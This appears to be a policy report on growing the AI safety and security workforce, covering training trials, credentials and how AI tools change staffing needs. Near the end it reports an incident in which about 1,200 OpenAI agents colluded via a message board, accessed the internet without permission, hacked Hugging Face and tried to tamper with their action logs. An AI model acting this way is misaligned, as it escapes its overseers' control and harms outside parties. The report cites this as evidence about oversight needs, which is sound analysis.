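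The federal CyberCorps scholarship tries to ensure by contract that its graduates enter the workforce. It pays students' tuition and a living allowance, and they must then work in government, usually at a federal agency, for as long as the scholarship lasted. Anyone who does not must repay the money as a loan. This worked as long as agencies were hiring. In 2025 the federal government froze much of its recruitment and cut staff, and graduates struggled to find jobs that met the requirement.

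The cost of each government entrant depends on how many graduates find a post. If a scholarship costs $100,000 and 90 per cent of graduates enter government, each entrant costs about $111,000. If only half can find a post, each costs $200,000, even though the teaching and the students are just as good. Making the remaining graduates repay the scholarship as a loan recovers some of the money, but it punishes them for a decision that agencies made and is likely to deter future applicants. The scholarship also adds more people to government than to the cybersecurity workforce as a whole, because most students who have already chosen a security degree would have entered the profession anyway.

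In an apprenticeship, an employer hires someone first and then trains them while they work, so nobody finishes training without having had a job. The number of places therefore depends on what employers are willing to pay for, but it can still overstate how many workers are added. In 2022 the American government ran a four-month campaign for cybersecurity apprenticeships and announced more than 7,000 new apprentices, of whom only about 1,000 worked for private employers. The largest contributor was a Defense Department scheme that lets members of the armed forces earn a civilian qualification for their military work. The qualification may help them find a job later, but it does not immediately add anyone to the workforce.

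### Randomised trials

The best evidence that training changes careers comes from American programmes that prepare low-paid workers for jobs in one industry. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews several that researchers tested by randomly choosing which applicants, among those who passed an initial screening, could take the training. Because the two groups differ only by chance, any later difference in their average earnings that is too large to be due to chance is an effect of being offered the training.

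In the trials, people in the training groups earned 12 to 34 per cent more after training than those in the control groups. The gain came mostly from better jobs in better-paid industries and less from higher employment.

| Programme | Training | People in the trial | Gain in earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | Four providers, in IT, health care, manufacturing and other industries | 2,564 | About a quarter in the second year at Per Scholas, the IT provider; less on average |
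| Year Up | Six months of classes and a six-month internship, for people aged 18 to 24 | About 2,500 | Roughly $7,000 to $8,000 a year |
| Project QUEST | Support through longer courses in San Antonio, mainly in health care | About 400 | Around $5,000 a year |

WorkAdvance is the training programme most relevant to AI security, because one of its providers, Per Scholas, taught IT support in New York in about 15 weeks. *Costs, Benefits, and Five-Year Impacts from the Workadvance Evaluation* (Schaberg and Greenberg, 2019) describes the trial, which enrolled people in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio between 2011 and 2013. Three years of follow-up showed that the effects could last beyond two years, and in some cases grew. Per Scholas had the largest and most lasting gains. The other providers followed the same model but did less well, so a funder cannot assume that copying a successful programme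 will reproduce its results.

Gains at the other two programmes also lasted, for at least five years at Year Up and nine at Project QUEST. Trainees earned less than the control group at first, because they were studying instead of working. An evaluation that stopped after a year would have found that both programmes reduced earnings.

WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one in five applicants, after checking that they had the basic skills and motivation to finish the programme and satisfy an employer. This screening happened before the lottery, so it does not bias the comparison, whereas selection biases a survey of MATS alumni because nobody knows how similar people fared without the programme. But WorkAdvance's gains apply only to applicants who passed the screening, and a provider that doubled its places by admitting people it now rejects might not produce the same gains.

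Katz and colleagues argue that employers did not provide the training themselves because the skills were transferable and certifiable, so a firm that paid for them risked losing the worker to a competitor. Small employers of security staff told RAND they had the same fear. The programmes also worked because they opened well-paid industries to people who would normally have struggled to get in. Staff kept helping trainees advance after placing them, according to the NYC Center for Economic Opportunity's *WorkAdvance Executive Summary* (2016).

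The trials suggest some caution about AI safety placement rates. If trained people earn 12 to 34 per cent more than the control group, the programme accounts for only 11 to 25 per cent of their earnings, even though the programmes in these trials are among the most successful ever tested. Training may have a larger effect on which occupation people enter than on what they earn, since few low-paid workers would have moved into IT support on their own. But fellows in AI safety are mostly graduates with good alternatives and a prior interest in the field, so I expect their additionality to be nearer the lower half of the cost table.

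Random assignment is the easiest part of the Year Up evaluation to apply to research jobs. A fellowship could screen applicants as it does now, then draw lots among those near the cut-off, where its judgement is weakest. Long follow-up matters too, because a fellow who returns to a doctorate may look like a failure after one year and a success after four. Employer payments can also show demand. Year Up spent about $28,000 on each participant, and employers paid more than half of that in return for interns. If AI companies and institutes paid for fellowship places, that would be better evidence that they need the people than any survey.

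The size of the earnings gains in the trials does not carry over to the AI security and alignment workforce. The trials measured what trainees earned, and a trainee who gets a better job benefits even if another applicant would otherwise have had it. Such a placement adds nobody to the field, which matters to a funder who wants to expand it, and the trials did not measure how often this happened. Such displacement probably matters less in IT support, where employers fill many similar posts every year, than in a field where 200 people may apply for one research job.

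The skills differ as well. In 15 weeks, Per Scholas could teach trainees to repair computers and give them a certificate employers recognised. Ten weeks is enough for a good engineer to learn the tools of interpretability and finish a small project, but not to learn which problems are worth working on, and no examination tests that judgement. The senior security schemes are closer to the programmes in the trials, because their participants already have the difficult skill and lack only knowledge of AI systems and a way into the field, which a short course can supply.

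## What credentials do

Training often ends with a credential the trainee can show an employer, which can do three things. It can help people learn a skill as they prepare for it. It can signal a skill the holder already had, as when an experienced engineer passes an exam without studying. Or it can keep others out, if a law or an employer bars people who lack it. A certification is voluntary proof of skill from a private body, while a licence is legal permission to do work that is otherwise forbidden, so licences exclude people by design.

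Whether a credential teaches, signals or excludes matters to a field that wants to grow. Teaching adds capacity. A signal creates no new skill, but it can help employers find able people they would have overlooked. Exclusion shrinks the workforce, although those who remain may be better on average and will probably earn more.

### Three effects and one pay gap

| What to look at | If it teaches | If it signals | If it excludes |
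|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in pay over a career | Lasts while the skill is useful | Fades as employers see the holder's work | Lasts while the rule does |
| A second, similar credential | Raises pay if it teaches something new | Adds little | Adds nothing unless another rule requires it |
| People who gain most | Those who learn most | Those with little else to show, such as beginners | Those already inside |
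| Number of people doing the work | Rises | Stays much the same | Falls |

The difference in pay between holders and non-holders is the simplest evidence, but it does not separate these effects. A pay gap can appear even when a credential does nothing. Suppose 100 engineers do security work. Half earn $150,000 because they are very good, and the other half earn $100,000. A new exam is easier for the better engineers, so 40 of them pass it and only 10 of the others do. The 50 holders then earn $140,000 on average and the 50 non-holders $110,000, a gap of 27 per cent, although the exam has not changed anybody's pay.

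### What studies of pay have found

Economists have studied licences more than certifications. *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market* (Kleiner and Krueger, 2013) found that 29 per cent of American employees had a licence, based on a national survey of only about 2,200 people. Licensing was associated with about 18 per cent higher wages, and certification with a much smaller difference.

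*Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing* (Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner, 2018) uses a 2012 federal survey of more than 25,000 workers, 28 per cent of whom held a licence or a certification. The pay gap between holders and non-holders narrowed as the comparison groups became more alike.

| Comparison | How much more holders earned |
|---|---|
| All workers | 23.6% |
| Workers of similar age, education, sex, race, region and type of employer | 8.0% |
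| The same, within detailed occupations | 6.5% |
| The same, leaving out occupations in which everyone needs a licence | 5.7% |

About three-quarters of the raw gap therefore came from who the holders were and which jobs they did. The remaining 5.7 per cent may partly reflect differences that the survey did not record, such as ability or ambition. But misreporting probably makes the estimate too low. Of the 138 doctors in the survey, 31 reported no licence or certification, although doctors need a licence to practise.

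In the last of these comparisons, people with a licence earned 4.8 per cent more than people with no credential, and people with a certification earned 7.5 per cent more. If exclusion were the main source of the gain, licences should raise pay more than certifications do. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparison is a poor test of exclusion because it leaves out doctors, nurses and other occupations in which a licence may raise everyone's pay.

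*Beyond Traditional Academic Degrees* (Baird, Bozick and Zaber, 2021) reviews studies that use other designs, and their results are mixed. Ingram compared workers in metropolitan areas that cross a state border, where licensing rules can differ between neighbours, and found that a licence raised wages by 4 to 8 per cent. Redbird compared states that license an occupation with states that do not, over 30 years, and found no link between licensing and wages. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing reduces total employment. Gittleman and colleagues found that licence holders were more likely to have a job. This is compatible with lower total employment, because a licensing rule can help the people who meet it while shutting out a larger number who do not.

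Baird and colleagues tried to remove the effect of ability by using the share of people of the same sex, race and education in the same metropolitan area who held a credential. People whose local peers often get credentials are more likely to get one too. If the peers' rate is unrelated to a person's own talent, it works a little like randomly encouraging some people to get one. The researchers found large employment gains, mostly for women, and larger wage gains for people without a bachelor's degree.

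The method fails if peers' credentials reflect something else about the area that also affects job prospects. For example, a city with several large hospitals may have many licensed women and also many jobs for women without a licence. Baird and colleagues adjusted for local unemployment and each group's average wages, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

Levy Yeyati, Seyal and Henn (2025) tried the same approach on American CVs in *The market value of non-degree credentials*, but it was too weak to give a precise answer. Their main results, which bear more directly on the difference between skill and signal, are correlations across 37.7 million CVs. A worker's first credential was associated with 3.8 per cent higher pay if it was relevant to the job and 1.8 per cent if it was not. Each further relevant credential was associated with another 1 per cent, and further irrelevant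 ones with no increase. Levy Yeyati and colleagues interpret the 1.8 per cent as mostly signal and the extra gain from relevant credentials as skill.

That reading is plausible but uncertain. They call a credential relevant when it is unusually common in the worker's occupation, but it may be common because employers demand it, in which case it would work by excluding people who lack it. When they compared people within the same occupation, the first relevant credential was worth 1.9 per cent in pay, the first irrelevant one was worth 1.3 per cent, and further relevant ones added nothing on average. They also estimated pay from job titles, employers, locations and seniority, so their figures would miss a pay rise that someone received in the same post.

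Beginners and people without degrees gained most from credentials, as signalling theory predicts. The first relevant credential was associated with about 6 per cent higher pay for people early in their careers and 3 per cent for experienced workers. Most recruits to AI safety are graduates, and graduates gained about half as much as workers without degrees, so a certificate would probably do little for their pay.

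Carruthers and Sanford (2018) compared adults who finished courses at Tennessee's public technology centres with those who dropped out. People who earned a diploma made $707 to $1,034 more per quarter than those who did not finish, and at least three-quarters of the gain from shorter certificates came from moving to a different industry. Finishers and dropouts may differ in persistence, but the finding suggests that a credential can move workers between fields, as AI security needs.

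### The CISSP and the experience rule

Cybersecurity has no licence but many certifications. The best known is ISC2's CISSP, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional. ISC2's *CISSP Experience Waiver Updates* (2026) lists requirements beyond passing the exam, including five years of full-time work in at least two of eight areas, such as network security or software security, and an endorsement from someone in the industry. A degree in computing or another approved certificate can replace one of the five years. Someone who passes the exam without the experience can be an "Associate of ISC2" for up to six years while gaining it.

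This rule makes the CISSP a stronger signal, but it also makes the certificate's effect on pay harder to measure. If pay in security rises by 4 per cent with each year of experience, a person with five years earns 22 per cent more than a newcomer even without the certificate. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Careers Are Expanding, but Skills Must Be Proven* (2026) reports that median salaries among holders of its certifications range from $95,200 to more than $140,000, depending on certification, experience and role. These figures don't measure what such experienced people would have earned without the certificate.

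Surveys that ask certificate holders what they gained have the same weakness. In ISC2's *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications* (2026), 67 per cent of respondents said that vendor-neutral certifications, which are not tied to one company's products, had brought them better pay. All 1,533 respondents held at least one, and 91 per cent of those in work were managers. People who got a certificate and then left the profession had no chance to answer. ISC2 warns that the results do not represent cybersecurity professionals in general.

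### When a certificate works like a licence

The US Defense Department comes closest to making cybersecurity certificates compulsory. From 2005 it required its staff and contractors in many security roles to hold an approved certificate. The certificate worked like a licence imposed by a single employer, because even a skilled engineer could not fill one of those roles without it. The department's Manual 8140.03, issued in 2023, relaxed the rule. People can now qualify through approved education or training instead, but they must also show that they can do the job.

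The rule still gives people a reason to get certificates. In ISC2's 2026 survey, 34 per cent of holders said they looked for recognition in frameworks such as the department's when choosing a certification. Anyone who wants a similar rule for AI could study the effects of the 2023 change. If units that began accepting training in place of certificates had no more security failures than before, the old rule was turning people away without improving security.

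Private employers can exclude people even when no official rule does. ISC2 (2025) surveyed 929 managers in six countries who had recently hired beginners in security. For entry-level posts, 34 per cent required the CISSP and 38 per cent required the CISA, an auditing certificate from ISACA. Both require five years of experience, so a beginner cannot hold either. Some managers may have meant only that candidates should have passed the exam, but a beginner reading the advert would not know that.

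The wider market is no more consistent. According to NCSES, employers often expect beginners to have worked in computing already, and they vary widely in the credentials and experience they want. Only 13 per cent of the openings that CyberSeek tracked were available to people with a two-year associate's degree. A credential is a useful signal only if employers interpret it in the same way. If one employer requires a CISSP and another requires a degree and a different certificate for the same work, beginners cannot tell which to get and may pay for several.

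Employers do not rely on certificates alone. In ISC2's survey of managers, 84 per cent said their organisations gave entry-level and junior applicants a skills test. Employers also do not always enforce their stated requirements. ISACA (2025) found that 46 per cent of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from outside the field.

Using certificates as a filter is reasonable to defend. Dan Houser, who chaired ISC2's board in 2024, wrote in the foreword to the survey of managers that recruiters often see more than 1,000 applications on the first day of a posting, many with CVs that AI has polished. Employers learn very little from a CV that takes no effort to write, while a supervised exam still takes time and knowledge to pass. Houser has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument holds for any test that applicants cannot easily fake.

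### A million free places

ISC2 tried to open the profession to beginners by offering a free online course and exam for its entry-level certificate, Certified in Cybersecurity, with no experience required. The scheme began in August 2022 and stopped taking new people in May 2026. ISC2 said it had passed its goal of a million enrolments. The exam now costs $199, according to ISC2's *FREE Entry-level Cybersecurity Training + Certification Exam*, and holders pay $50 a year to keep the certificate.

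When ISC2 (2026) announced the end of the programme, it reported that more than a million people had enrolled, more than 570,000 had taken the course, and more than 65,000 had earned the certificate, or 6.5 per cent of those who enrolled. Nearly 9,000 participants went on to a more advanced ISC2 certificate. Among employed certificate holders, 65 per cent worked in cybersecurity and 22 per cent in other IT jobs.

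The 65 per cent is misleading as a placement rate because many holders already had relevant experience. ISC2 (2025) found that 45 per cent of them had already been working in cybersecurity. They typically had six years' experience, and holders who came from IT typically had ten.

The difference between the two shares is 20 percentage points, or about 13,000 of the 65,000 holders, which is a rough estimate of how many people the certificate could have brought into security. The true figure is probably lower, because the 65 per cent leaves out holders without a job and some IT staff with ten years' experience would have moved into security anyway. The two shares also come from different surveys. Even 13,000 would be 1.3 per cent of the people who enrolled, spread over 178 countries and almost four years.

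The scheme may still have been worthwhile. A free course lets people find out that they do not want the job, and ISC2 counts this as one of its aims. But the certificate did less for pay than ISC2's survey of experienced holders would suggest. Of the certificate holders working in cybersecurity, 10 per cent reported a pay rise and 7 per cent a promotion within their first certification cycle. Many would have had a rise in that time without the certificate.

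### Certificates for AI security and governance

Certification bodies have begun to offer certificates in AI. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) has offered one in AI governance since 2024. Its exam covers how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply to them, and how an organisation should oversee the systems it builds or buys. Candidates need no experience. In August 2025 ISACA introduced a certificate in AI security management, open only to people who hold the CISSP or ISACA's own certificate for security managers. CompTIA's SecAI+, available from 2026, tests how to secure AI systems and how to use AI tools in security work. ISC2 is preparing an AI certificate.

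These exams suit the many companies that use AI systems made by others. The IAPP certificate is useful evidence for a bank hiring someone to keep its chatbot within the law. It is much less useful for an AI company hiring someone to stop a foreign intelligence service from copying its model weights. That work requires skill with large computing clusters, hardware and insider threats, and a good score on a written exam is weak evidence of such skill. The most informative part of ISACA's certificate is probably its entry condition, since the CISSP already requires years of security work.

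Interest in these qualifications is high, but it does not reliably predict how many people will hold them. Government Technology quotes an ISC2 executive as saying that 70 per cent of the professionals in its 2025 survey were pursuing AI qualifications. The free certificate shows how far enrolment can exceed completion.

Independent evidence of these certificates' value will take years to arrive. The CVs that Levy Yeyati and colleagues studied run only to July 2025, before ISACA's and CompTIA's certificates existed. The first studies are also likely to overstate the certificates' value, because the earliest holders will include many people who were already well paid in senior AI governance or security jobs. An employer could learn more by giving the same practical task to holders and non-holders with similar experience, such as finding planted faults in a small training cluster, and marking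 the results without knowing who held a certificate.

### What stands in for a credential in alignment

Alignment research has no recognised certificate. Employers rely on fellowships, papers and work trials.

A fellowship such as MATS teaches people through a mentor and also shows employers that a selective programme chose them over many others. Comparing fellows with applicants who were offered a place and turned it down could help to separate the two effects. Both groups carry much the same signal, so if those who declined do just as well in the field, the teaching adds little. The comparison could mislead, because some will have declined in order to take a good safety job.

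Papers show the work itself, which no exam does. They are less useful for judging one person, since a reader cannot see which of several authors had the idea. They also favour university researchers over company staff, who publish less.

Work trials come closest to measuring what an employer wants. In the trial that Schons and colleagues ran, most of the consultancies fell short of a full recommendation, although they had looked capable on paper. But trials are expensive. Paying 200 applicants $1,500 each would cost $300,000, before counting the time of the senior researchers who mark the results. So employers test only a shortlist, which they choose based on fellowships, papers and personal recommendations. A talented engineer at a bank who has none of these may never reach the trial.

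### Whether alignment should have a formal standard

The best argument for a standard, open exam is that it would let people from other fields prove themselves without moving to Berkeley or London for ten weeks. Several employers could also use one result instead of each running its own test. ARENA's curriculum could serve as the syllabus, so a supervised exam would be fairly cheap to create.

The other argument for credentials is assurance. A regulator or an insurer often cannot judge a report that a model is safe, and may want to know that the evaluator is competent. The need is greater when the AI company pays the evaluator. Supporters of licensing make a similar case about doctors, and add that practitioners who can lose a valuable licence have a reason to keep their standards up.

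But credentials are hard to keep current because the material they cover changes quickly. A syllabus from 2022 would have had little on the AI agents that evaluators now spend much of their time testing, and a committee that revises an exam every few years would always be behind. The harder problem is that nobody knows how to test research judgement. Even experienced people seem to predict it badly. In one group, they gave modest early ratings to the two junior researchers who later did best.

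A compulsory standard would also exclude people the field needs. One METR employee estimates that the organization could have hired hardly any of its present staff if it had required even one year of full-time work in technical AI safety. At least half of the people on McAleese's technical list could not have met a five-year rule like the CISSP's, because his count doubled between 2022 and 2025.

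People already in the field would probably not have to meet the rule. Gittleman and colleagues note that when an occupation becomes licensed, existing workers normally keep their jobs without passing the new test, which is one reason they tend to support licensing. In a milder example, Ira Winkler, the critic of ISC2's workforce gap, told Bradbury that he received his CISSP before there was an exam. In alignment, the incumbents who wrote the test would include staff of the largest AI companies, and a test that reflected their methods could shut out researchers who think those methods are wrong.

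A voluntary certificate avoids most of this harm. Kleiner (2017), in *The influence of occupational licensing and regulation*, argues that government certification can inform buyers about quality with less of the monopoly effect of a licence. Certification would suit some AI safety jobs much better than others. An examiner can check whether someone can run a standard evaluation, document it and keep the test questions out of the training data, and a regulator has good reason to want that proof. Research on new alignment methods has no such list of tasks, so a certificate for it would mostly show that someone had learned the previous year's techniques.

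Even a voluntary certificate can become a barrier if employers begin to demand it out of habit, as the managers who ask beginners for a CISSP seem to do. So it should be shown to predict job performance before anyone relies on it. Several employers could together give 100 new recruits a trial version, hide the scores from their managers, and compare the scores with ratings of the recruits' work a year later. A hundred people would be enough to detect a moderate correlation. The employers would have to hire without seeing the scores, because if they took only people who scored well, the scores would vary too little for a useful comparison.

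## How AI tools change the number of people needed

Any target for the size of the field assumes something about how much work one person can do, and AI tools are changing that quickly:

people needed = work to be done / output per person

Suppose a funder wants safety work that would occupy 1,000 people without AI. If AI tools let each person do 2.5 times as much, 400 people are enough, and a funder who still trains 1,000 has trained 600 too many. But AI can also add to the work, because there are more systems to test and more attacks to stop. If the work grows fivefold, the funder needs 2,000 people even with the tools, twice the original number.

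### When AI does part of the job

Most jobs in the field mix tasks that AI does well with tasks that people still have to do. The effect on total output is

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

where f is the share of the work that AI takes over and s is how many times faster it does that share. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a job used to take one unit of time, the automated part now takes f/s and the rest still takes 1 − f.

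If AI does 70 per cent of a job ten times as fast as people did, the whole job takes 37 per cent of the original time (30 per cent for the part people still do and 7 per cent for the part AI does), a speed-up of about 2.7 times. Even if the AI's part took no time, the same people could produce at most about 3.3 times as much, because the rest would still take 30 per cent of the original time.

| Share of work automated | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Highest possible speed-up | People needed for the old work of 1,000, if AI is 10 times as fast |
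|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 766 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 550 |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 370 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 190 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 109 |

The share f has to be a share of the time the work used to take, but companies usually publish other figures. For example, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. If writing code had taken 30 per cent of a researcher's week, automating 80 per cent of it would automate only 24 per cent of the job.

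Another Anthropic figure is a closer measure of f. The proportion of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If f is 26 per cent, the speed-up can be at most 1.35. The real speed-up could be larger, because the figure leaves out work that AI did mostly by itself under closer supervision. It could also be smaller if some of the 26 per cent is work that nobody would have done before.

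The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. If checking takes a fraction c of the time the automated work used to take, the denominator grows by f × c. If AI does 70 per cent of the work ten times as fast, a c of 0.2 lowers the speed-up from 2.7 to just under 2, and at a c of 0.9 the tool saves no time. Alignment research probably has a high c, since a subtle mistake in an experiment can take nearly as long to find as the experiment took to run.

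### What researchers have measured

Evidence about AI tools dates quickly. The AI agents that all failed the consultancies' three-day safety task in the summer of 2025 are now several generations old. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest security tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time human experts need for them. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, and by February 2026 that it doubled every 4.7 months. Over a two-year workforce training plan, the tasks models can complete would become eight times as long at the first rate and about 34 times as long at the second.

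In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced software developers took 20 per cent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools. That result is now out of date. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers refused to join the next trial because they did not want to work without AI. The trial was therefore probably missing the people who gain most from the tools, which would make the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

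METR then assessed the progress of a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

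The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR chose between these figures.

The models' progress is not the same as their makers' output, and a doubling of the first implies a much larger rise in the second. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the reasoning. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.) A model's ability depends on how much computing power trains it and on how efficient the training methods are. Faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, so the methods must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour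 and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally,

pace of improvement ∝ √(labour × computing for experiments)

Without more computing power, research needs four to nine times the labour to move two to three times as fast. Because each discovery also makes the next one harder, Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times the labour, but stresses that this is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

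A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with AI completing 26 per cent of work with little supervision. Even if that work now took people no time, the other 74 per cent would have to go 7.4 times as fast. That is possible if AI writes nearly all the code and analyses most of the results, but self-reports are weak evidence for it. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. In an online discussion of a post on the subject by Kwa, a METR researcher, a commenter considered the case in which half of the work is not coding and coding cannot replace it. Output can then at most double, however fast the coding gets.

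None of these figures measures the output of safety researchers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns that tasks whose results are hard to verify may not have sped up as much as coding and mathematics, and much alignment work is hard to verify. But Chan and colleagues cite an April 2026 experiment in which AI systems produced better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had. Work on safety problems with a clear score will probably speed up first.

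If AI tools speed up safety research less than other AI research, the safety field needs more people to keep up. Suppose AI makes the researchers who build models ten times as productive and safety researchers three times as productive. To keep the same ratio of safety work to model-building work, a company would need more than three times as many safety researchers per model builder as it has now.

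### Counting AI labour in researchers

Chan and colleagues also estimated how many human researchers one company's computers might one day equal. Their method, from Epoch AI, divides the amount of text the company's models could produce in a day by the amount that corresponds to one researcher's daily work.

OpenAI, by their estimate, has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which stands for one working day. So

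10¹³ / (5 × 10⁵) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. The number of tokens in a researcher's day could be ten times lower or higher, so Chan and colleagues give a range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate rests on the assumption that AI matches human experts at AI research and costs about as much to run as today's systems. The division cannot test this because it measures how much text the models write, not how good the text is. A model that wrote 500,000 tokens would count as one researcher-day whether or not it succeeded at the task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not replace one brilliant one.

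Reaching 20 million would also take all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, most of which presumably serves customers, and research needs computing power for experiments as well. Improving efficiency makup for some of this. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware.

If a company with 2 million researcher-equivalents, the bottom of the range, assigned 1 per cent of them to safety, it would add 20,000, several times the number of people in the field on any current estimate. A funder who expects expert-level AI in two years should therefore judge a five-year training scheme very differently from one who expects it in 15 years.

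### More flaws and more attacks

In security, AI is already adding to the work on both sides. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, broke into it in all 12 attempts without human help. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026)

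*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so the public version could not simply do the same to a real company. But the article also reports that attacks that used to need a skilled team are becoming cheap, and that Britain's cybersecurity agency responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

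A few months earlier, models still could not carry out very hard attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in tests on real software and hardware, the previous version solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard and none in the top tier. The model before that, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved 17 per cent of the hard ones. If that trend continues, models will soon solve some top-tier challenges.

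Defenders can use the same abilities. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several models to search a test copy of their research platform for configuration mistakes, and found and fixed several real ones. No comparison group worked without AI, so the exercise does not measure how much time the models saved.

Somebody still has to deal with the flaws that AI models find. Wired-Gov's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos helped identify 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, whereas an earlier Anthropic model had found 22. If an engineer took two days to confirm and fix each flaw, the 22 would take 44 working days and the 271 would take 542, or about two and a half years for one person. AI will write many of the fixes too, but a browser maker will want a person to approve changes to code that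 hundreds of millions of people run. The workload may also shrink as models clear the backlog of old flaws.

### Junior posts

Junior staff have traditionally done the work that AI is taking over fastest. In a security operations centre, where analysts watch for intrusions, beginners sort through automatic alerts and pass the serious ones to senior colleagues. In a survey of 947 people by the SANS Institute and its certification arm, GIAC, 74 per cent reported that AI was already affecting the size or structure of their security teams (SANS Institute, *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong*, 2026).

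Only 16 per cent reported a cut in headcount. Among organisations whose roles had changed, 32 per cent had reduced the number of security analysts, 26 per cent threat intelligence analysts and 22 per cent incident responders. The SANS Institute describes these as entry-level posts. That fits analysts who watch alerts better than incident responders, who often need experience. If the organisations with changed roles are the same 74 per cent, about 24 per cent of all respondents' organisations cut security analysts. That is more than the 16 per cent with fewer staff, so some must have moved analysts to other roles or replaced them with other staff.

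The same employers were creating other jobs. Among those that added roles, 34 per cent had hired AI security specialists and 32 per cent AI security engineers. Twenty-seven per cent of respondents said posts for people with at least 15 years' experience were the hardest to fill, compared with 4 per cent who named entry-level posts. More than half of senior hires took six months or longer.

In an ISC2 survey of security staff in the summer of 2025, 28 per cent had built AI tools into their operations and another 41 per cent were testing or evaluating them. Of the teams using the tools, 63 per cent reported a significant boost to productivity and 21 per cent reported no meaningful effect. Respondents expected AI to create work, and 73 per cent thought it would require more specialised skills. But they were describing tools more than a year older than today's, and existing staff are poor judges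 of how many beginners their employers will hire next year.

Neither survey shows that AI caused the loss of junior posts. In ISC2's survey, 39 per cent of respondents reported hiring freezes, which affect beginners most because they don't already have jobs. The few openings for beginners reported to NCSES also date from before most teams had AI tools. CyberSN's count of American job adverts did not separate junior posts from senior ones.

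Payroll records would be better evidence. Researchers could compare how the number of analysts in their early twenties and the number of older analysts changed at each employer after it adopted AI tools. If only the younger group shrank, and it did not shrink at employers that cut budgets without adopting the tools, AI would be the likely cause. Job adverts could provide a similar test if researchers sorted them by required experience.

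Even a proven fall in junior posts would not mean that the field needs fewer people. For example, a security team might have six junior analysts on $80,000 and four senior staff on $200,000. AI then takes over most of the alerts, so the team needs only two juniors, but attacks increase and the company now has AI systems to protect, so it needs seven seniors. The team now needs nine people instead of ten, but the wage bill for a full team rises by 22 per cent, from $1.28 million to $1.56 million. If the company cannot find three more seniors, it has a team of six. The headcount would have fallen by 40 per cent, which looks like the result of automation, but a third of the posts the company wants to fill would be empty.

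Beginners who are no longer hired cannot become the next senior staff. James Lyne, the SANS Institute's chief executive, made this point when he warned against signalling that AI will replace the lower end of the profession.

### Whether people will have to check the work

Many people in AI expect AI to do most of the work in safety and security. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, think AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI could complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. If they are right, someone who starts a doctorate now would graduate into a field where AI does most of what a doctoral student does, and a 2030 workforce target based on today's output per person would be far too high.

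The opposing argument is that as AI does more work, more people are needed to check it. Chan and colleagues also supply much of the evidence for this. They describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on security tests coordinated through an improvised message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. Reliable oversight of AI by other AI systems remains an unsolved problem, and recent models have become harder to oversee. As people do less of the research themselves, they may also lose the skill to spot errors in it.

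Even if the two sides agree on how much labour AI will supply, they can disagree about headcount, because headcount also depends on how much AI labour one person can supervise. A company that gives 20,000 AI researcher-equivalents to safety needs 100 people if each can check the work of 200. If each can check the work of only 20, it needs 1,000 people, nearly as many as all the organisations on McAleese's list employ.

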